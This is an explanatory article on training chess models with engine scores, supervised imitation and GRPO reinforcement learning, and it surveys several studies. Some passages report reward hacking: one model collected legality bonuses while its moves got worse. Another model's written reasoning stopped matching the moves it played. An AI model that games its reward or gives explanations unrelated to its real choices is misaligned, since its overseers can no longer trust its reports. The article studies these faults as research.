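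Puzzle sites can also discover extra solutions when engines improve. Bennedik recalculated more than 75,000 checkmate puzzles with newer versions of Stockfish. In one, White is three pawns down but can force a win with a knight check. The newer engine also gave White a large advantage after a quiet queen move or a quiet rook move, so Bennedik removed the puzzle. A shallow search can also miss a second solution. In the thread *Puzzle with 2 solutions*, a user reports two winning first moves, evaluated at +50 and +16 pawns, and says that Stockfish doesn't find the second at low depth.

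### Moves that keep a win but never finish it

A wide band can also reward a model for making no progress. If every winning move earns full credit, a model with a queen against a bare king can shuffle its pieces until the fifty-move rule makes the game a draw. Networks trained to imitate an engine also show this fault. Narrowing the band doesn't help, because the winning moves all have the same value.

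The grader needs a second criterion for these positions. If a tablebase gives the distance to mate, a move that shortens it could earn 1.00, any other winning move 0.99, and a move that throws away the win 0. The extra 0.01 has almost no effect when some answers in the group throw away the win, but when all of them keep it, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes that 0.01 the whole training signal. If four answers shorten the distance to mate and four only keep the win, their advantages are +1 and −1. The same magnification is harmful when the differences between rewards are noise, but here the difference is exact.

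No such table exists for won middlegames, so the grader can instead use the slope of the Lichess curve to reward progress. Another option is to train on complete games and give an unfinished win no more credit than a draw.

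## Training a model to imitate the engine

Engine scores can also train a model directly, without serving as rewards. In supervised training, the model receives a position and the engine's answer, and each update makes that answer more probable. If the model gives the right answer a probability of *p*, the loss is −log *p*, which falls to zero as *p* approaches 1. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the model doesn't have to find a good move on its own before it can learn from it. When the model has already had other training, researchers call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They often use it to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

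### Three kinds of label

The model can learn to predict the engine's best move, the value of the position, or the value of each legal move. The table uses the disputed puzzle from the previous section, where one move gives mate and the engine scores two others at +3.6 and +3.4 pawns. As before, we assume that there are 30 legal moves and that the fourth-best scores 0.00. The values come from the Lichess curve and are sorted into 128 equal bins.

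| Target | Label for this position | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | the mating move | 4.9 bits |
| Value of the position | 100% | 7 bits |
| Value of each move | 100%, 79%, 78%, 50% and 26 more | 210 bits |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of 30 moves takes log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, and picking one of 128 bins takes 7. The labels carry less information than these figures because many are easy to guess, such as the low value of a move that gives away the queen.

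The best-move label marks the other 29 moves as equally wrong, as exact-match grading does. The position's value shows that the player to move is winning, but not which moves win. The move values contain both of the other labels, since the highest identifies the best move and gives the position's value, but they require about 30 engine searches instead of one.

A best-move model picks its move in a single run. With a position-value model, a program tries each legal move, has the model evaluate the resulting position, and chooses the move that leaves the opponent worst off. A move-value model scores each legal move, and the program picks the one with the highest score. Both value models run once per legal move, or about 30 times per turn.

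### The DeepMind study

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such labels in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024) to train a network that plays strong chess without search. They retitled the paper *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* when they revised it in October 2024.

The researchers took 10 million Lichess games and removed duplicate positions, leaving about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each position and another 50 on each legal move, producing 15.3 billion move values. This would have taken a single processor about 8,680 days, or nearly 24 years. The researchers used the Lichess curve to convert the scores to win percentages, sorted them into 128 bins and recorded every forced mate for the mover as 100%.

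The network predicts a probability for each bin, so it can represent uncertainty. After a risky sacrifice, for example, it can put some probability on a win and some on a loss. The move's value is the average over the bins, weighted by probability. The ordinary loss treats a neighbouring bin as being as wrong as a distant one, so the revised version uses HL-Gauss, a loss that spreads each label over nearby bins. In a test with small networks, the one trained with HL-Gauss solved 82.0% of puzzles, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary loss and 80.8% for a network that predicted a single number. Using anywhere from 16 to 256 bins made little difference, with results between 83.0% and 84.4%.

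Removing duplicate positions from the training data mattered far more. A network trained on distinct positions solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one trained on positions as often as they occur in real games, where the same openings recur, solved only 49.9%.

The next table gives the main results from the February version. AlphaZero is DeepMind's earlier self-taught chess program. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs.

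| Player | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 85.5% | 2007 |
| Network, 136 million | 92.1% | 2224 |
| Network, 270 million | 93.5% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, 400 search steps per move | 95.8% | 2502 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 99.1% | 2706 |

According to the paper, a puzzle counts as solved only if the network's moves exactly match the stored line, which would reject alternative mates. But *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), which follows the same evaluation, also accepts any other move that mates at once, so the original scoring may have done so too. Either rule rejects a slower mate. The difference between the rules is probably small, because Stockfish scored 99.1% with no way to tell which of several immediate mates was in the answer key. Strict matching can therefore have lowered its score by at most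 0.9 points.

The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups rarely meet so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably than people do.

The forum post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* questioned whether the program plays at grandmaster level. Its author later added that, according to the researchers' unpublished results, the program is as good as they described. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) still avoid the term "grandmaster-level" in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because online ratings are well above those from over-the-board play and nobody has tested such networks at slow time controls. The evidence supports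 very strong blitz play against people, but not grandmaster strength in general.

### Which label worked best

The researchers also trained a small network on each of the three kinds of label and had the networks play each other. Elo ratings are relative to the network trained on best moves.

| Target | Puzzles, same games | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
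| Value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

One million games yield about 1.6 billion move values but only 55 million positions. Networks trained on move values did better than those trained on position values because they had more data. The advantage disappeared when each network got 40 million labels.

The best-move network stayed about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because its labels discard so much information. They suspect, but didn't test, that training on the engine's preferences among all the moves would largely close the gap. Another possible reason is that the value networks run once for every legal move, so they use about 30 times as much computation per turn.

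Move values exist only for legal moves, so a network trained on them doesn't learn which moves are legal. When the choice included all 1,968 possible move codes, the move-value network picked a legal move in 0.5% of ordinary test positions, compared with 99.5% for the best-move network.

### Repetitions and dithering

The network had two defects in play, one caused by its input and the other by its labels. Its input is only a FEN, which doesn't record earlier positions, so the network could turn a win into a draw by repeating a position for the third time. The researchers added a check that sets the value of any such move to 50%. This prevents the immediate mistake, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

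The second defect appeared in positions that were already won. Every forced mate was labeled 100%, however many moves it took, and the top bin also covered every evaluation above about +1,316 centipawns. In one game the smallest network could have forced mate in three with a knight check, but it chose a different check that led to mate in five. That move also wins, but the network keeps no record of earlier turns, so it may switch to a different line on its next move, and a longer game gives it more chances to blunder.

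The researchers used Stockfish to help the network finish won games. When the network gave each of its top five moves a win probability above 99% and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them. The network's 2895 rating therefore reflects play with some help from an engine.

Giving quicker mates higher labels would not fix this alone. With the mate scores that python-chess uses for the Lichess curve, mates in one through seven would all still fall into the top bin. The bins would have to be narrower near 100%, or the model would need a second target.

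### Later models

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a language model's architecture entirely on game data, including 54.3 billion move values for chess. Stockfish 16 computed these values, spending one second on most positions and 15 seconds on a smaller set. The model learns to list legal moves with their values and then name the engine's choice. This teaches it which of several winning moves to play, so it can finish games without an engine.

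The new model reached an Elo of 2923, against 2926 for the earlier DeepMind network in the same tournament. The extra labels and parameters therefore brought no clear gain in strength, although the new model no longer needed outside help. With a tree search of 2,000 steps, which took about 12 minutes per move, its Elo rose to 3209. Full-strength Stockfish, with two seconds per move, was rated 3474.

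Schultz and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write out a small search in its answer. The training data left out the quickest wins, and the model again played aimlessly. The researchers had to stop its games once either side was 1,200 centipawns ahead.

Language models trained on best-move labels have played weaker chess. In *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ChessLLM, a 3-billion-parameter model, on positions paired with Stockfish's best move. It matched Stockfish's choice in about 40% of test positions. Adding positions from long games raised its rating by 350 points.

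ChessLLM's reported rating of 1788 is too high for its results. The rating comes from 100 games against a weakened Stockfish rated between 1570 and 1720. ChessLLM won 30, drew one and lost 69, which under the standard Elo formula implies a rating about 143 points below its opponent's, or roughly 1430 to 1580. The model also had up to ten attempts per turn to produce a legal move. The quality of the labels is uncertain too, because the paper gives search depths of 12 to 200 in one place and a depth of one in another.

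Other researchers have changed the network or the teacher. In *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, Hamara, Rivas and colleagues (2025) trained a network to place positions with similar evaluations close together. Their system picks moves that lead towards favourable regions. It reached an estimated Elo of 2593 when searching six half-moves deep and keeping only a few promising lines. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* used Stockfish 17 as the teacher.

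The strongest networks of this kind come from the Leela project, where the teacher is an earlier network combined with search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes training on games in which a 100-million-parameter network searched 600 nodes per move. Games from a different type of network produced students of almost the same strength, which suggests that the teacher's playing strength matters far more than its design.

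### Can a student beat its teacher?

A student can do better than its labels if the errors in them are random. Suppose a teacher plays the best of 30 legal moves 60% of the time and otherwise picks a move at random. Over many examples, the best move appears about 61% of the time and each of the others about 1.3%. A student that learns these frequencies and samples from them plays only as well as the teacher, but one that always chooses its most probable move never makes a mistake.

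In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result and tested it on human games. They trained separate models on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. When the models almost always played their most probable move, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, but the third didn't exceed the players it had learned from. Their explanation is that weak players make varied mistakes, which cancel out like the errors of individual voters, while stronger players' moves are less varied.

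Noise in engine values can similarly average out across positions, because a network trained on thousands of similar positions tends towards the average of their values. Ruoss and colleagues found that giving Stockfish more time to label each move did not help small networks, which solved 84.0% of puzzles with 50 milliseconds per move and 83.3% with 500. This is consistent with noise averaging out, but the networks may also have been too small to benefit from better labels. Even the largest DeepMind network remained about 400 Elo points below Stockfish, so the limit in that study was how well the network could copy Stockfish, not the quality of the labels.

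Training on more examples reinforces an engine's systematic errors instead of averaging them out. If Stockfish scores every fortress of a certain kind at +250 centipawns, the Lichess curve gives each one a label of 72%, although the true value is 50%. Tablebases can correct such labels in positions with up to seven pieces. In positions with more pieces, the results of actual games can help, because a fortress that the engine scores as winning will usually end in a draw.

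A correct label may not suit the network being trained. A sacrifice may be the best move for Stockfish because it will find the five precise moves that must follow, but a network that plays without search might score better with a simpler move. Miłosz and colleagues identify this mismatch and also note that the network's own play leads to positions unlike those in the training games.

They addressed both by training a released Leela network further on games against itself, rewarding game results instead of agreement with a search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network had failed, the correct move was its second choice, so imitation had already taught it to rank that move highly. A comparison network fine-tuned only on puzzles gained more puzzle accuracy but lost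 about 260 Elo in play.

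## Rewarding a language model for good moves

A model trained to imitate an engine needs the engine's answer for every training position. In reinforcement learning, the model instead proposes its own moves and a program scores them. The program checks only the final move, so the model can first write out analysis in whatever form helps. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 trained language models on chess this way. All four report better play, but their results differ on whether the training taught the models something new or made them more consistent at what they could already do.

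### One step of training

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three general-purpose language models on about 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each step of the training went as follows:

1. A program picks 128 positions and writes a prompt for each, with the FEN, the list of legal moves, a reminder of how the pieces move and a request to reason before choosing.
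2. The model answers each prompt eight times. It samples its words at random, so the eight answers can differ.
3. The program looks for a move between a pair of answer tags.
4. It scores the move. The binary version of the reward gives 1 for the keyed move and 0 for anything else, and the graded version gives a value between 0 and 1.
5. GRPO compares each score with the other seven for the same position and adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely.

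A full run had 150 steps, enough for one pass through the data and about 154,000 answers. It took roughly 14 hours on four A100 graphics processors.

Neither of the two models that Hwang and colleagues tested learned anything useful without the list of legal moves.

The score also includes 0.1 for using the tags correctly and 0.1 for writing in English. These bonuses can matter more than their size suggests. If none of the eight answers contains the keyed move and only one lacks the tags, GRPO's rescaling gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, the most extreme value possible in a group of eight, and the model learns only about tag use from that position.

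A bonus for legal moves can make a model play worse. An early version of the reward in *The Weight of Silence* added points for legality to points for move quality. Legality was easier to improve, so the model collected those points while its moves became worse than before reinforcement learning. In the final version, an illegal move gets the minimum score, and the engine evaluates only legal ones. With this reward, one stage of training raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, but agreement with Stockfish's first choice stayed flat.

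### How often a group contains no right answer

A model learns nothing from a binary reward when all eight of its sampled answers to a position miss the keyed move, because they all get the same score. Figures from Zhang and colleagues show how common this is. They sampled eight answers for each of 100,000 positions from two models without special chess training. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave the keyed move in 5.73% of its answers, and the 7-billion-parameter version in 8.90%. Random guessing among 30 legal moves would find it 3.3% of the time.

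The table shows how often a whole group would miss if every answer had the same chance of being right.

| Chance that one answer is right | Groups of 8 with none right | Groups of 32 with none right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 5.73% | 62% | 15% |
| 8.90% | 47% | 5% |
| 41% | 1.5% | almost none |

The real shares are higher, because a model's successes cluster in the easier positions. A binary reward is therefore rare for a weak model. It is also noisy, because many of the remaining groups contain a single lucky guess. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and training reinforces everything the model wrote before the move, whether or not it helped to find the move.

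A graded reward helps because answers that all miss the keyed move can still differ in quality. But if the model gives the same move eight times, all eight answers get the same score, just as they would with a binary reward. A first round of SFT helps by making each answer more likely to be right. When that chance is 41%, almost every group of eight contains a right answer, at least in positions of average difficulty.

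### A value network as the reward

Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. For the graded reward, they used DeepMind's largest chess network, which predicts Stockfish's evaluations and can score a move without search.

Hwang and colleagues tested the models on 10,000 other puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move of the stored line. With the binary reward, the smaller Qwen model and the Llama model failed to learn. The graded reward generally worked better, and it also beat using SFT to train on the best moves. But no model solved more than 25–30% of the puzzles, whereas they put expert human performance at 60–80%.

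Errors in the reward can't be the main reason for this plateau, because the network that provides the reward solves 95.4% of the puzzles. However, the network learned to value all forced mates alike, so a slower mate can earn almost as much as the one in the answer key, which is the only line the test accepts.

Hwang and colleagues blame a lack of chess knowledge. They gave the original models a FEN and one to five moves and asked for the FEN of the resulting position. All six models, the three above and their instruction-tuned versions, scored 0.0%. When asked to choose the better of two moves, the best model scored 53.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

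These results show that the models had very little chess knowledge at the start, although the first task is strict, since one wrong character in the FEN counts as failure. The results are weaker evidence about the plateau, because Hwang and colleagues ran both tasks on models without chess training. The scores therefore don't show what the trained models still lacked when they stopped improving.

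The plateau may even overstate the models' chess ability. The prompt lists the legal moves in SAN, which marks every checkmate with a hash. In one published example, the list includes `Qg7#`, and the trained 3-billion-parameter model picks it. Mate-in-one puzzles make up 14% of the Lichess database, so if the test set has a similar mix, a model that only looked for the hash could get about halfway to the plateau. When Hwang and colleagues switched to UCI, results got much worse. They suspect that the models had seen far more SAN than UCI in their original training data. Losing the signs for check and checkmate is another possible cause, and a run using SAN without those signs would help separate the two.

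Turning the network's values into ranks made little difference to the final accuracy. The ranks helped the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to learn faster at first, while the Llama model did better with the values themselves for most of the training. (The paper's printed formula gives the best move a rank reward of 0 and the worst a reward of 1. This is presumably a slip, since the models trained on ranks improved.)

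### Teaching explanations first

To test whether the models lacked chess knowledge, Hwang and colleagues trained them on 1,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o3 model before reinforcement learning. The trained models wrote more thorough analysis, but their performance levelled off at about the same point as before, and the Llama model got worse.

Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, got much better results with about 40 times as many explanations. They started with a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that solved almost none of their test puzzles. For each of 39,609 training puzzles, Stockfish searched to depth 24 and produced the best line. The researchers gave this line, with the puzzle's themes and rating, to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and told it to write four to ten sentences of analysis as if it were solving the puzzle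 itself. The small model learned to reproduce this analysis from prompts that contained the position, a list of the pieces and the legal moves in UCI, but not the engine's line or the themes.

In trials with 8,000 explanations, accuracy after SFT was 20.1% with the instruction to pretend and 16.3% without it. Showing Gemini several candidate lines instead of only the best one lowered accuracy to 17.6%. The amount of data had a larger effect, with accuracy rising from about 20% with 8,000 explanations to 29.7% with 16,000 and 40.9% with the full set. This makes it less surprising that 1,000 worked solutions did little for Hwang's models.

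Tang and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on another 39,585 puzzles. The model gave 32 answers per position, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it chose the move in the answer key and 0 otherwise. They used a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, skips groups in which every answer earns the same reward. They call the resulting model C1. The next table shows the model's accuracy on 900 test puzzles before and after this stage.

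| Puzzles | Number | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100 | 51% | 65% |
| Intermediate | 100 | 30% | 39% |
| Advanced | 100 | 30% | 39% |
| Expert | 100 | 26% | 22% |
| Selected by theme | 500 | 46.2% | 53.6% |
| All | 900 | 40.9% | 48.1% |

The overall gain of 7.2 points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The fall on expert puzzles is four puzzles, which could easily be chance. Tang and colleagues suggest that the explanations become unreliable on hard puzzles, which limits what reinforcement learning can build on. In a further trial, training only on hard puzzles reached 43.0%, which fits this idea. But the model also finds fewer right answers on hard puzzles, so it would get less signal from them even if every explanation were sound.

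C1 also outscored its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 40.8% of the test puzzles on its own. This is less remarkable because Gemini was given the solutions when it wrote the explanations, so the chess knowledge in them came from Stockfish.

Tang and colleagues also tried giving partial credit to a move that starts or ends on the same square as the puzzle's answer. With half credit, accuracy fell to 39.3%, below its level after SFT. With a credit of 0.2, it reached 41.6%. They conclude that simple binary rewards work better than handmade ones. The trial supports that only for partial credit based on matching squares, which has little to do with how good a move is, since moving the right piece to the wrong square can lose the game. They didn't test a reward based on the engine's evaluation.

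C1's 48.1% is not comparable to the 25–30% in Hwang's study, because Tang and colleagues score only the first move of each puzzle. A model with an independent 48% chance of finding each move would fully solve 23% of two-move puzzles. C1 would probably do somewhat better, since later moves are often easier than the first, but the scoring could still account for much of the apparent gap between the two studies.

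### Making the model try other moves

Zhang and colleagues developed verbalized action masking for positions where the model keeps giving the same few moves. The method lists the allowed moves in the prompt. If none of the eight answers contains the engine's best move, the program removes the legal moves the model just tried from the list and prompts the model again, for up to four rounds. GRPO treats each round as a separate group.

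Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and the first eight answers contain only three different ones, all of them poor. The second prompt allows only the other 27. Four rounds of eight answers, with three new moves in each round, would cover 12 of the 30. Without the method, 32 answers might contain only the first three moves.

The study used the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The reward was Stockfish's expected score, which had worked better than win probability or rank under ordinary GRPO. Hwang and colleagues, however, had found little difference between values and ranks in the end. The two comparisons differed in move notation and in the source of the values, and neither paper reports repeated runs that would show how much the results vary by chance.

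Both models solved more held-out puzzles when trained with the method than with ordinary GRPO on the same number of answers. The smaller model trained with the method also solved more than the larger one trained without it. This is good evidence for the method because many of the lists used in training leave out the model's favourite moves, while in the puzzle test it has to choose well with those moves available.

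Zhang and colleagues also compared training on a fixed set of 100,000 positions modelled on Hwang's puzzle data with training on a stream of positions from games the model played against a weakened Stockfish. The fixed set gave better puzzle accuracy, and the game positions gave a lower average centipawn loss in full games. The model trained on game positions had an advantage in the full games, because its training opponent had the same settings as one of the two test opponents. Even so, the result fits the earlier evidence that puzzles use only some of the skills a player needs. Game positions are therefore the better training source for a model meant to play whole games.

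### How much the starting model matters

The studies so far began with models that companies had trained on unknown mixtures of text, so nobody could say how much chess the text included. Shen and colleagues removed this uncertainty by training their own models from scratch on human games, at ten sizes from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, they applied it to six of the sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and based their main analysis on 36 runs at four of those sizes. They have released 680 saved versions from 28 of the models in Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models*, so other researchers can repeat parts of the analysis.

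These models read and write only chess moves. During supervised fine-tuning, they learned to write out several possible continuations and then choose one. Reinforcement learning then used about 62,000 mostly easy puzzles, with groups of eight answers. A model received a reward of 1 only if it played every move of the stored line, and the first wrong move ended the attempt.

The clearest result is that models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next move in human games that weren't in its training data. The rank correlation between loss and puzzles solved was between −0.93 and −0.99, depending on the amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

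Shen and colleagues turned these relationships into a formula and tested it by predicting each run's results from the other runs. On puzzles rated 1600 to 2400, its predictions of the share solved were typically off by 1.9 percentage points. When they predicted all the largest model's runs using only runs with smaller models, the typical error rose to 4.8 points. The formula also suggests that the best split of a computing budget gives reinforcement learning about 20% of the total for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. These percentages apply to small models trained only on chess and may not hold for others.

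*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) found a similar dependence in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The SFT data shaped what reinforcement learning achieved, and several measurements taken after SFT predicted the final performance. One of the paper's tasks asked for a move in UCI notation without listing the legal moves. Hwang's models had failed to learn without that list and had done much worse with UCI, so those limits probably reflect how little chess his models knew at the start.

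### One attempt or sixteen

In Shen's study, reinforcement learning reliably raised pass@1, the share of puzzles a model solves in one attempt. It did much less for pass@16, the share it solves at least once in sixteen attempts. Pass@16 rose for the 20-million-parameter model but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones, and it fell slightly in some runs. More pretraining was often a better use of computing time for raising pass@16.

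Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@16. Suppose that before training a model solves one puzzle in 30% of attempts and a harder one in 10%. Its average pass@1 is 20%, but its average pass@16 is 91%, because it usually solves even the harder puzzle at least once in sixteen attempts. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% and average pass@16 falls to 50%.

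Shen and colleagues looked for both effects in the probabilities that a 50-million-parameter model gave to individual moves. They averaged these probabilities over 128 samples of the model's written analysis for each puzzle. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move that was already the most probable.

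On one puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one, `b6e3`. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves but left `b6e3` low. During 750 steps of reinforcement learning, `b6e3` became the model's first choice, although `b6b4`, a wrong move by the same piece, kept a considerable share.

This is more than a uniform sharpening of the model's preferences. Sharpening raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results, which widens the gaps between moves but never changes their order. It therefore can't explain a move that climbs from near the bottom to first place. Shen and colleagues fitted the best single power to all the puzzle positions, and it accounted for only about 17% of the difference between the model's move probabilities before and after 750 steps.

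### Does the training add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, including whether a rare move that becomes a favourite counts as one. According to Shen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mainly strengthens a model's existing preferences. Their evidence was that the original models matched or beat the trained ones when both had many attempts at each problem. Hwang and colleagues interpret the plateau in their own results the same way.

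The strongest evidence on the other side comes from outside chess. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model on puzzles in which it shrinks a string of letters to a single letter, one rule at a time. For example, one rule might turn `ae` into `c` and another `bc` into `a`. They limited the length of the answer, so the model could solve the harder puzzles only by combining steps, such as turning `bae` directly into `a`. Its pretraining data contained no combined steps.

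Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test puzzles when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. After training with a reward that checked only the format and the final letter, it could reliably solve such puzzles within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could confirm that most of the shortcuts were valid. They found a similar effect when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to simplify logic circuits.

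They also found that a model fine-tuned on its own successful answers improved faster at first than one trained with reinforcement learning, but then stalled. Fine-tuning copies everything in a successful answer, including wrong steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, also uses the failed answers, so it discourages steps that are more common in them than in successful ones. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that chess models fine-tuned on their own correct answers did worse than GRPO-trained models on both puzzles and games.

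Several differences in design could explain why the studies disagree. The most important is how rare a solution has to be before a researcher calls it absent. Shen and colleagues set the threshold at 5%. But a move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in 28% of groups of eight attempts, where GRPO can reinforce it, and in 48% of groups of sixteen. Making such a move the model's first choice is a real improvement, but the model could already find it. The hardest letter puzzles give much stronger evidence that a solution was absent, since 1,024 attempts produced none.

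That stronger test is hard to run on single chess moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, random guessing finds the correct one at least once in 16 attempts 42% of the time, and at least once in 136 attempts 99% of the time. Any model that varies its answers enough would therefore seem to have the ability already. Whole lines are a better test, because guessing three moves in a row succeeds only about once in 27,000 attempts.

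Training length also differs. In the letter puzzles, shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps after about 12,500. Hwang's runs stopped after 150 training steps and Shen's after 500 to 5,000. Training steps aren't equivalent across such different models, but a short run could level off before any new strategy appears.

The starting model also matters. Abdulsalam and colleagues first gave theirs thorough practice in every basic rule, so reinforcement learning had solid skills to combine. Hwang's models couldn't reliably work out where the pieces stood after a move, which left reinforcement learning little to combine. A plateau in such models is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning could do for a model that knows the rules well.

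The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning in chess mostly makes a model more reliable at finding moves that it already found occasionally, including some it found very rarely. None of the four chess studies shows a model solving whole lines that its starting version missed in a thousand attempts. The letter puzzle results make it plausible that a chess model could do so with a strong starting model and a long training run, and Shen's released models would be convenient for testing this.

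The first thing to check when designing a training run is how often the starting model finds the keyed move, which can be estimated from a few hundred sampled answers. If the rate is below a few percent, SFT on tens of thousands of engine-checked examples is likely to help more than changing the reward. A graded reward is safer while most groups contain no right answer. Once most groups contain at least one, a binary reward is enough for puzzles. This advice about rewards combines results from separate studies, none of which compared binary and engine-graded rewards on the same model after substantial SFT.

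The table sets the four chess studies side by side. The outcomes come from different tests, so the percentages don't rank the methods.

| Study | Starting model | Training positions | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | General models, 3 to 8 billion parameters, little chess knowledge | 19,200 from puzzles | Keyed move, or a value from DeepMind's network | 25–30% of whole puzzle lines at best; the binary reward failed for two of three models |
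| Tang and colleagues | General model, 4 billion, after SFT on 39,609 explanations | 39,585 puzzles balanced by theme | Keyed move | First-move accuracy up from 40.9% to 48.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | General models, 3 and 7 billion | 100,000 fixed positions, or positions from the model's own games | Stockfish's expected score, with tried moves removed | Better than ordinary GRPO; fixed positions favoured puzzles, game positions favoured games |
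| Shen and colleagues | Chess-only models, 20 to 680 million, after SFT on written-out lines | About 62,000 puzzles, mostly easy | Whole line correct | Pass@1 rose; pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models |

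## Finding what the reward fails to check

A reward that depends only on the final move gives the same credit to a sound explanation and a false one. Suppose two answers to puzzle 00008 both give the winning rook capture, `e6e7`, one with the explanation that it threatens mate on h7 and the other with the explanation that it protects a white bishop that isn't on the board. Both earn a reward of 1, so GRPO makes both explanations more likely.

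A model can also raise its reward without getting better at chess, by finding an easier way to earn it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Neither fault is visible in the reward itself, so finding them takes separate measurements.

### Good moves with unrelated reasons

Dionisopoulos and colleagues took such measurements before and after reinforcement learning. They trained their Qwen2.5 model on four tasks:

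- Play a good move without seeing a list of legal moves. The score is the move's rank, from 1 for the best legal move to 0 for the worst.
- Pick the best of five listed moves.
- Pick the worst of five listed moves.
- List every legal move of one piece. The score is the number of moves that appear in both the model's list and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either.

In the two five-move tasks, a clear gap in engine evaluation separates the right answer from the other four moves.

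The researchers first trained the model with SFT, comparing several kinds of data. One kind pairs a position with the engine's best move, without reasoning. Another gives the best line for four to six half-moves, followed by the expected change in evaluation. One example is `e8c8 f3d2 h5g6 d1e1 g6c2 d2c4`, followed by −21 centipawns.

For the larger runs, the researchers mixed small amounts of their other data into each kind and trained on 60 million tokens. A third run used the single-move data first and then the line data. They then applied reinforcement learning, using about 16,400 questions with eight answers to each. The table shows results on 400 positions per task, before and after reinforcement learning.

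| Measure | Single moves | Best lines | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal answers when choosing freely | 55% → 98% | 52% → 93% | 54% → 98% |
| Average rank of those legal moves | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.83 |
| Five-move tasks, average of the two | 31% → 59% | 30.5% → 59.5% | 31% → 63% |
| Moves named in the reasoning that are legal | 48% → 83% | 48% → 88% | 47% → 90% |
| Reasoning quality, from 1 to 10 | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 5.1 → 4.8 |

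The single-move and best-line models performed about equally well on the five-move tasks, and the single-move model was better at choosing moves freely. But the single-move model's reasoning stopped matching its moves. In one published answer, the reasoning discusses moving the king to f2 and then activating the rooks, but the final move is `b2b3`, which appears nowhere in the reasoning.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the single-move model can choose good moves without written reasoning but explains them poorly, so it may be justifying a move it has already chosen. This fits the training data, which taught the model to name a move at once. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the move, but not agreement between the move and the text. The best-line model had practised writing out moves and replies, which may have made its written analysis more useful for choosing a move.

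After reinforcement learning, a smaller share of the moves named in the model's reasoning were illegal, although no part of the reward measured this. The researchers had another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, list the moves that each text mentioned, and a chess program checked them against the current position. This check is objective, but it can count a legal future move as an error, and it cannot detect when the model names only legal moves and then plays a different one.

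### What a language model's verdict is worth

The quality score in the table also comes from a language model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b graded the reasoning in each answer from 1 to 10 on effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness, meaning how well the final move followed from the reasoning. The table shows the average of the three marks. An average of 2.2 shows a real problem with faithfulness, because even if the other two marks were at their minimum of 1, faithfulness would average less than 5.

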